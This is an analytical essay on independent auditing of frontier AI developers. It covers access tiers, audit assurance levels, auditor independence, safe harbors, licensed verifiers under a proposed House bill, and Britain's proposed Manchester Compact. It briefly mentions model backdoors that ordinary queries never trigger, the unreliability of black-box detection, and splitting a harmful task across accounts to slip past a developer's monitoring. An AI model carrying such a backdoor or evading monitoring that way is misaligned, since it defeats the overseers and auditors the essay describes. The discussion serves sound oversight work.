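*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds an intermediate level, grey-box access. It also cites Casper and colleagues for the point that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The table adds access to records and staff, from which an overseer can learn about the company as well as the model.

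| Access | What an overseer can do | Example of a fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | A safeguard that a known trick defeats |
| Some internals (grey-box) | See some internal signals and train the model further on chosen data | A dangerous ability that a little extra training brings out |
| Full internals (white-box) | Examine the weights and all the internal signals | A backdoor that ordinary questions never trigger |
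| Records and staff | Read training data, logs and minutes, and interview employees | A warning that managers ignored |

More access to a model cannot replace access to the company. The full weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would not have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June. A reviewer deciding whether a model is dangerous probably learns most from its internals, while an accident investigator may learn more from emails and interviews.

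Developers have a good reason to limit access, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that only a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material, reading it on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to see. That idea looks weaker since METR and Redwood found serious mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, because an auditor could not catch such mistakes without seeing the original.

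If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would give an auditor some leverage without a subpoena, if customers or regulators care about the result.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief test from a deep audit. At the first level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At the second, auditors examine the whole company and take less on trust. METR's assessment of four companies, published in May 2026, probably went some way towards the second level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth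 level.

### Publication and legal protection

Most outside evaluators of AI work under privately negotiated contracts, and the public sometimes does not learn who they are. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Under their proposal, the company's board would receive the full report, and the public could receive a shortened or redacted one. The company could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, as the parties to an NTSB investigation can.

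Evaluators have begun to write minimum conditions for their own work. Dave and colleagues cite a set from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. These conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

Published findings can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state which model version and safeguards it covers, and that the resulting certification lapse or drop to a lower level if either changes significantly. Customers could then tell when a favourable report no longer applied.

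Researchers without a contract also face a legal problem. For example, a researcher may want to test whether a developer would notice an attacker who splits a harmful task across several accounts. The test may break the developer's terms of use, but asking for a special account would spoil it. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. A developer could promise not to sue them or close their accounts, but it could not waive the rights of other people harmed by a test. The conditions for protection would need to be strict, because testing harmed outsiders in 2026.

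### A small and closely connected profession

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

Many of the people qualified to join them used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage himself worked at OpenAI until 2024. The paper would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require others on the team to disclose theirs. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. But a long wait could exclude much of the available expertise, so recent employees might instead do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. That seems a reasonable compromise if the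 lead auditor knows enough to question what they report.

Independence is difficult for the audit firms too. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that a client threatens an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and more than ten to stay under 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so it would also need other kinds of work.

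An overseer can come to serve the interests of the company it checks without being bribed. It may worry about not being invited back, a concern OpenAI's investigators acknowledged. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer may also avoid making enemies there. Waiting periods before inspectors can take such jobs help with the second problem, but only a legal right of access would remove the first.

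### Agency, licensed verifier or non-profit

Governments could check AI systems themselves, license private firms to do it, or leave it to non-profit evaluators that reach agreements with developers. The middle column below follows a discussion draft from June 2026.

| Question | Government agency | Licensed private verifier | Non-profit working by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | Lawmakers and officials | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer and the evaluator |
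| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Presumably the developer | Donors, sometimes developers |
| What can it see? | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Whatever the developer grants |
| What can it publish? | Depends on the law and on officials | Reports go to the government and are exempt from freedom of information requests | Depends on the contract |
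| What follows from its findings? | Orders or fines, if the law provides them | Fines for obstruction, and recommendations | Mostly publicity |

A government agency with legal powers does not need the developer's consent. It can also examine classified threats, which private evaluators usually cannot do.

However, elected officials can direct an agency, underfund it or close it, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Agencies also struggle to match developers' salaries, and they may be reluctant to admit that a standard they set is wrong.

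The Federation of American Scientists criticises Executive Order 14409 because the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold for review and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

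The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sets out the second design. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. CAISI's director would license these firms and could revoke a licence if, for instance, a firm lost its independence or the models it had verified proved inadequately protected.

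The verifier would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. It would assess the developer's risk controls and legal compliance. If an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell the director. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

This is a serious attempt at continuous monitoring, and private firms could probably hire experts faster than a government agency. Competition might also produce better methods. But the developer would choose its verifier, as plants did in Gujarat under the old rules. The draft leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the director and does not itself set a rule on rotating verifiers. Developers would have to report what action, "if any", they had taken on a verifier's recommendations, though the director's regulations could make some corrections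 compulsory.

The draft also gives verifiers very broad protection from lawsuits. If a model that a firm had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the firm only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them without some protection, but this much protection removes a strong reason to be careful. The threat of losing a licence would have to be their main incentive instead.

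Another difficulty is that the draft would make CAISI responsible for American leadership in AI and faster adoption as well as for licensing verifiers. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The verification scheme would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for perhaps four audits of each developer.

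The draft could adopt more of the Gujarat experiment's design and still use private verifiers. CAISI could assign them, pay them from a levy on developers, and have another firm recheck some of their findings. With few verifiers, CAISI would have to consider expertise when assigning them, but developers would no longer choose their own.

Non-profits working by agreement with developers have produced most of the detailed outside evidence so far. They can start without a new law, engineers may speak to them more freely than to a regulator, and they can change their methods between visits. Their main weakness is that they need the developer's permission, and the most careless developers have the most reason to refuse. Third-party testing of Chinese frontier models was especially limited in early 2026.

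The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants a profession of for-profit and non-profit auditors to replace these occasional visits. A separate body would accredit and discipline them, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. Government buyers could require audits from their suppliers, which would press developers to accept them even without a general law.

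AVERI has not settled on who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues listed insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy among the possibilities, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about the losses they cover, so an insurer whose policies excluded catastrophes would have little reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risks. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits. This is a reason for someone else to set the standards and fees, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

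### Britain's Manchester Compact

A national scheme has limited reach over models built abroad, and Britain wants an international agreement on the principles. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and public benefit.

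The one-line proposal for independent checks leaves all five questions about the overseers open. More detail may follow soon, because the UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own testers.

Britain has not yet given its institute a legal right to inspect developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order avoids a British rule that conflicts with other countries' rules, but it means Britain will ask those countries to accept checks it does not yet require at home.

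Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Foreign inspection would be especially sensitive because Chinese data laws and American export controls restrict what an overseas auditor may see. Governments might more easily agree to have their own experts check developers against a common standard and to accept each other's results, as the FDA does with some European factory inspections. The FDA accepts those results because it trusts the European inspectors, and the United States and China would have to build that trust first.
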